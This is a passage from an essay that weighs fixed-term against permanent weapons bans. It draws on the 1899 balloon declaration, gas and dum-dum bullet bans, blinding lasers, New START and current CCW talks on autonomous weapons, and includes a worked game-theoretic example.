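Other scholars see more value in acting early. At a University of Oxford seminar, Neil Renic of the University of Hamburg described three stages at which states might regulate a weapon: ex ante, before anyone has used it in battle; in media res, while it is in use but not yet widespread; and post facto, after long and wide use. Writers usually treat the balloon declaration as ex ante, because the few earlier attempts at bombing from balloons had little effect.

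Defenders of regulating weapons in advance argue that even a poor first attempt can help, because later lawmakers borrow from it. They are responding to the objection that nobody can write good rules for a weapon they cannot yet picture.

Their best example of a treaty making it easier to ban a weapon it didn't cover is the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration, which banned small exploding projectiles. When Britain began making the expanding "dum-dum" bullet in the 1890s, it argued that the treaty did not apply because the bullet did not explode. Critics replied that the bullet violated the spirit of the treaty, and the 1899 Hague conference banned expanding bullets as well. Britain held out at first but accepted the ban by 1907.

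Defenders of early regulation similarly argue that although the 1899 ban expired, the idea that law should govern bombing survived through Article 25 and the 1923 rules. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the 1923 rules as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Binding treaty rules came with Protocol I in 1977. Even in wartime, governments seemed to feel that they owed an explanation for bombing. When France first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, it said the factories were making poison gas.

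The decades of city bombing are a serious problem for the argument that an early rule can be useful even if its benefit arrives 70 years later. The Royal Air Force estimated that it had destroyed at least 40 per cent of each of more than 20 German cities. It is hard to see what would count as failure if a rule followed by such destruction still counts as useful.

Fear of retaliation is also a better explanation for much of the restraint that did occur. When Franklin Roosevelt appealed to governments in September 1939 not to bomb civilians, Britain, France and Germany all agreed. Germany then bombed Poland heavily, and justified this by pointing out that Warsaw was a defended city. It was much more careful with Britain. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference mainly to this fear, since Poland could barely hit back and Britain could.

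The 1899 conference banned gas shells as well as bombs from balloons, but neither ban kept these weapons out of the First World War. Afterwards the norm against gas grew stronger, while bombing cities became normal. Since both weapons were subject to an early ban, the existence of such a ban cannot explain this later difference.

It is also doubtful that Protocol I derives from the balloon declaration, because it restricts targets, which is closer to what France wanted in 1907. The principle behind it was stated before either Hague conference, in the St Petersburg Declaration, which held that the only legitimate object in war was to weaken the enemy's military forces.

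Early efforts to regulate bombing may well have helped later lawmakers, but the declaration itself probably contributed little. Defenders of early regulation accept that the campaign for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons seems to have failed, since Ukraine and others have begun using crude autonomous drones. But they think campaigners' work on definitions and on "meaningful human control" could be useful if states become more willing to act. This seems plausible, and it does not depend on whether a ban has a time limit.

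### Blinding lasers as a rival precedent

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent for campaigners who want a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which had lobbied for the laser ban, answered 16 objections to a ban on fully autonomous weapons and called for a "legally binding prohibition" (Human Rights Watch, 2016).

Sweden and Switzerland began that campaign in 1986 with the International Committee of the Red Cross. Many governments thought the weapons were science fiction. In 1994 the Red Cross published a pamphlet to make the danger vivid, comparing lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. The threat became harder to dismiss early in 1995, when two laser weapons that could be used against people went on the market. The US Department of Defense dropped its opposition and cancelled its research programme. That October, states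 banned lasers designed to blind permanently by adding a protocol with no expiry date to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

No state had deployed blinding lasers when they were banned, though several were working on military lasers. Watts cites reports that the US Army was developing at least ten laser systems, apparently meant mainly to disable optical equipment. The ban still allowed lasers of that kind. Scharre and Lamberth add that it allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, so armies can get a similar battlefield effect without causing permanent injury. France, by contrast, had no similar substitute for airships in 1907.

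The objections to the two weapons also differed. Crozier objected to balloons because they were inaccurate, which engineers could fix, whereas people object to blinding lasers because they blind, which a better laser would do more reliably.

Critics raise both kinds of objection to autonomous weapons. Some worry that a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. This resembles Crozier's objection, and better software might resolve it. Others believe that no machine should decide to kill a person, which is closer to the case against lasers because no technical improvement would meet it. But autonomous weapons look much more like the airships of 1907 than like blinding lasers in military value. Armed forces are investing heavily in them, and some already use them.

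## Would a time limit make a ban on autonomous weapons easier to agree and keep?

Several writers have suggested pausing autonomous weapons instead of banning them. Most proposed pauses would end with an event, such as the signing of a treaty, rather than after a set number of years.

### Proposals for a pause

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, made the best-known proposal while he was the UN's investigator of unlawful killings. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called on every state to stop testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using autonomous weapons until there was an international framework for them, but set no end date.

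Heyns wanted to act early because vested interests resist control once armies have a technology, even though its risks are hard to know before anyone has built it. He wrote that armies first used aeroplanes only for surveillance and ruled out attacking from them, then changed their minds when they saw an advantage. This account is imprecise, since France and Germany had refused in 1907 to rule out bombing. The balloon declaration would have been a better example of early restraint, but Heyns does not cite it.

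Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, backed Heyns's call the same year. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. He thought a ban would rule this out before researchers had tested it. In his half of *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a debate in Communications of the ACM, he said a moratorium should last at least until states agree on what they are regulating and know whether the weapons can save civilians. He doubted that states would accept even a moratorium. He also compared a full ban to trying to ban bombing from aircraft, but didn't mention that 25 states once signed a treaty that came close to banning it.

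In *Beyond Deadlock* (2022), the Polish philosopher Zając proposed separate moratoria on autonomous weapons that target people, on very small ones, on ones that keep learning during combat, and on automating the work of more senior officers. He wanted a permanent ban only where he saw no possible benefit, as with nuclear-armed autonomous weapons. His moratoria would be "renewable, multi-year", which makes them the closest of these three proposals to the balloon declaration, but he does not mention the declaration or suggest how many years they should last.

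In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that restricted autonomous weapons but let officials approve them through a special procedure. The ethicist Wendell Wallach argued in *Terminating the Terminator*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that the directive should have declared a five-year moratorium on deployment. The 1899 ban was also set for five years, but Wallach's moratorium would have bound only the United States.

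A pause that depends on a condition does not run out if nobody renews it, but someone has to decide when the condition has been met. Heyns's condition, an agreed framework, is fairly easy to check. States still don't have one, so moratoria adopted in 2013 would still be running. The 1907 declaration has lasted for a similar reason, since it was to expire at the close of a Third Peace Conference that never met. Arkin's condition is harder to check. An army that wanted the weapons would probably judge its own tests, and it would have a strong reason to find that the weapons saved lives.

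### The case for an expiry date

A government that agrees to a five-year ban on autonomous weapons gives up less than one that agrees to a permanent ban. It doesn't have to predict how useful the weapons will be in twenty years, and if a rival cheats, it is bound only until the five years end. A time limit could therefore attract governments that would refuse a permanent ban.

A renewable moratorium also lets states revisit the ban as evidence about the technology comes in. Zając argues that nobody knows whether machines will ever be able to meet the harder requirements of the laws of war, such as recognising that a soldier is surrendering. If they can, a permanent ban would forgo the benefits, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to allow the weapons before they can comply.

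Even a ban that eventually fails can do some good. Zając argues this for regional bans, which he thinks Latin America and parts of Africa might accept. If such a ban collapsed after twenty years, the region would still have avoided the crude early weapons and would face more mature ones, which he expects to be better at sparing civilians.

Supporters of time limits also hope that a deadline will force governments to review the ban. The balloon declaration is poor evidence for this, because governments held no meeting when it expired in 1905. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a much better example. Whereas the balloon declaration set only an end date, the treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely.

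### The case against

If a ban ends on a set date, governments that want to keep it have to win a new agreement, and those that want it gone can wait. Under a permanent ban, a government that wants to leave has to withdraw and take the blame.

The timing of renewal is also awkward, because by the time states knew more about aircraft, which is when Crozier wanted them to decide again, they also knew who was ahead. In 1899 no government could be sure that it would have the best airships, so a common rule appealed to most of them. By 1907 France knew that it was ahead and that renewing the ban would mean giving up that advantage.

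A country can build up a lead while it waits for a temporary ban to expire, and this is easier if the ban covers only use. Parties to the balloon declaration were free to build airships during its five years, and France did. Heyns's proposed moratoria would also have stopped testing and production, so a country that respected them would have found it harder to build up a lead.

A time limit also makes little sense to people who object in principle to a machine deciding to kill. Heyns called this objection an "overriding consideration", and his moratoria would give states time to decide whether the objection is right. But a government that had already decided such killing was wrong would have no reason to let a ban expire.

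### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a state gains *u* from using a weapon and loses *c* if its rivals use it too. Assume that if one state starts, the others follow. Ending restraint is then worth *u* − *c*.

Early on, the weapon barely works, so *u* = 1 and *c* = 3 for every state. Ending restraint would be worth 1 − 3 = −2 to each of them, so they all sign a ban.

Some years later, one state has pulled ahead. Its *u* has risen to 6 while *c* is still 3, so it would gain 3 by ending restraint. If the ban has a fixed term, the state waits for it to expire and declines to renew it.

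Under a permanent ban, the leader would have to withdraw, which might anger its allies and its own public. If we count that harm as 4, the leader stays when it would gain only 3 by leaving, but withdraws if *u* rises to 8, because the gain is then 5. With these numbers, a permanent ban holds until *u* passes 7, while a fixed-term ban fails at its first expiry date after *u* passes 3.

In practice, governments do sometimes accept the drawbacks of leaving a treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, fearing a Russian attack, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which has no expiry date. Most of the other parties stayed.

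A permanent ban, however, might have won fewer signatures at the start, because governments look ahead. Suppose a state thinks it will become the leader with probability *p*. If it does not lead, its own *u* stays at 1. Suppose also that its refusal would prevent the ban, and that it gives the early and late periods equal weight.

Without any ban, the state loses 2 in the early period. In the late period, it gains 3 if it leads and loses 2 if it does not. It therefore benefits from refusing a permanent ban only if −2 + 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) is greater than zero, that is, if *p* is above 0.8. The state would sign a fixed-term ban at any value of *p*, because that ban prevents the early loss and no longer binds the state in the late period.

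A state with *p* above 0.4 would still prefer the fixed term, because 3*p* is larger than 2(1 − *p*). A government that puts *p* between 0.4 and 0.8 will argue for a time limit, and may threaten to walk out, but would sign a permanent ban if it had to. If the late period matters three times as much because it lasts longer, the threshold for walking out falls from 0.8 to about 0.53.

In this example, a time limit adds signatures only from governments that are fairly confident of leading, and these are also the governments most likely to let the ban lapse. Five years of restraint from them may still be worth having, but their signatures should not be taken as a sign that the ban will last.

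The pattern fits the early support for a ban on autonomous weapons reasonably well. About 40 states had endorsed a full ban when Zając wrote. He treated China as a special case and sorted the rest into states that expect no regular war in the next two decades and states that expect to fight a technologically superior enemy. Neither group has much hope of leading in these weapons. The pattern fits 1899 less well, because France and Britain both preferred a temporary ban to a permanent one, but Britain did not sign even the temporary one.

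### Three declarations from one conference

The 1899 conference adopted one declaration with a time limit and two without. All three applied only when every state in the war was a party, and all three allowed withdrawal after a year's notice. They are therefore better for comparing bans with and without a time limit than treaties from different periods.

| Declaration | Term | Military value | What happened |
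|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons | Five years | Low in 1899, much higher by 1907 | No party broke it, and it lapsed in 1905 |
| Gas projectiles | No expiry | Untested in 1899, high in the trench stalemate of 1915 | Germany used gas in 1915, and its enemies followed |
| Expanding bullets | No expiry | Low, because ordinary bullets also disable soldiers | Armies have largely kept it |

The gas declaration failed, although Germany had a technical defence at first. The declaration covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas, and on 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders. By 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas shells, so that defence no longer helped.

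The United States never joined the declaration against expanding bullets, but its army, like others, has generally fought with bullets that do not expand.

One of the two open-ended bans collapsed in the first major war that tested it, so leaving out an expiry date is not enough to make a ban last. These cases cannot show whether a permanent balloon declaration would have done better, because the three weapons also differed in military value. That difference explains the results at least as well as the length of the bans does, since armies kept the rule that made them give up the least military advantage.

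It may be an advantage for a ban to still be in force when a state defies it, because other governments can then accuse that state of breaking its word, as they could when Germany used gas in 1915. When states banned the use of gas again in 1925, they wrote that world opinion had "justly condemned" it. Nobody could accuse Germany of breaking the balloon declaration with its Zeppelin raids, because Germany had let that declaration lapse. This difference might help explain why the rule against gas recovered after the war, though gas had also disappointed many commanders, which made it easier to give up.

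### New START

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a modern agreement with a fixed term. It took effect in February 2011 and capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. It was set to last ten years, with one extension of up to five years allowed. The two governments agreed to extend it in 2021, two days before it would have ended.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump eventually turned this down and called for a new treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia said that month that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but either side can abandon this arrangement at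 any time.

The treaty lasted three times as long as the balloon declaration, so a fixed term does not necessarily make an agreement short-lived. But the treaty involved two countries with similar arsenals, and inspectors could count missiles. A ban on autonomous weapons would lack these advantages.

The treaty's end does not match the worked example very closely, because neither country had pulled far ahead of the other. One American complaint was that the treaty left out China, whose arsenal was growing. That complaint is closer to the worry behind the all-participation clause, that an outsider would be free to do what the parties had given up.

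### Verification and the war in Ukraine

Autonomy depends mostly on software, and a time limit would not make it easier to verify. An early reply to Heyns, in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objected that a moratorium has many of the same difficulties as a permanent ban. Both need a practical way to tell an autonomous weapon from a highly automated one.

Heyns himself explained that this is hard because robotics advances in small steps and the same machine can defuse a bomb or carry one. Some weapons have a human supervisor who can override them, but the supervisor may not be able to intervene in time if the machine decides in a fraction of a second. An inspector who saw a person at a screen would not know whether that person was in control.

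One long-time supporter of a ban warned in Communications of the ACM that even a moratorium does not fit easily into traditional models of arms control. Autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and states are likely to hide its use.

This weakens the argument for permanence in the worked example. The exit cost of 4 falls on a state that leaves openly or gets caught cheating. If the leader has an even chance of being caught, it expects to lose 2 and gain 3, so it cheats. Other states would have to catch cheating more than three-quarters of the time to deter it. A permanent ban that nobody can check may therefore be no stronger than a temporary one.

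Poor verification is a problem for temporary bans too, because governments meeting to renew a ban on autonomous weapons might first have to argue about whether anyone had kept it.

Narrow moratoria help with some of this. Inspectors can measure a drone, so a minimum size is fairly easy to check. They would find it much harder to tell whether a weapon had been learning during combat, as Zając admits.

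The larger difference from 1899 is that armies already use autonomous weapons. Scharre (2024), in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said it had fielded a fully autonomous drone in 2023. Armies gave up almost nothing when they agreed not to bomb from balloons in 1899, but even a short ban now would require Ukraine to give up something useful while it is fighting for survival. In the example, everyone signed because the weapons had little value early on, and that is no longer true of autonomous weapons.

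Zając also thought that a moratorium on targeting people would sacrifice little, because most of the military advantage lay in attacking equipment. That is harder to believe now that small drones in the war hunt individual soldiers as well as vehicles. His proposals on miniature weapons and on automating senior officers' work look more promising, because armies probably depend much less on either.

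Some campaigners would accept a rule that requires meaningful human control over the use of force instead of prohibiting a category of weapon. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, says that most people expect any new law to take this form. States could revise the details of such a rule as technology changes without giving the whole rule an expiry date.

### The deadlines in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in late 2026. By September 2025 the group had a draft text, and 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from it. The CCW works by consensus, so their support was not enough to start negotiations.

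*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two timetables proposed before the conference. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft by the end.

The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (Reuters, in The News International, 2026). The final text left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

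The two years are a negotiating deadline, not a temporary ban. Unlike the parties to the balloon declaration, the states that agreed to this plan can keep using the weapons while they negotiate.
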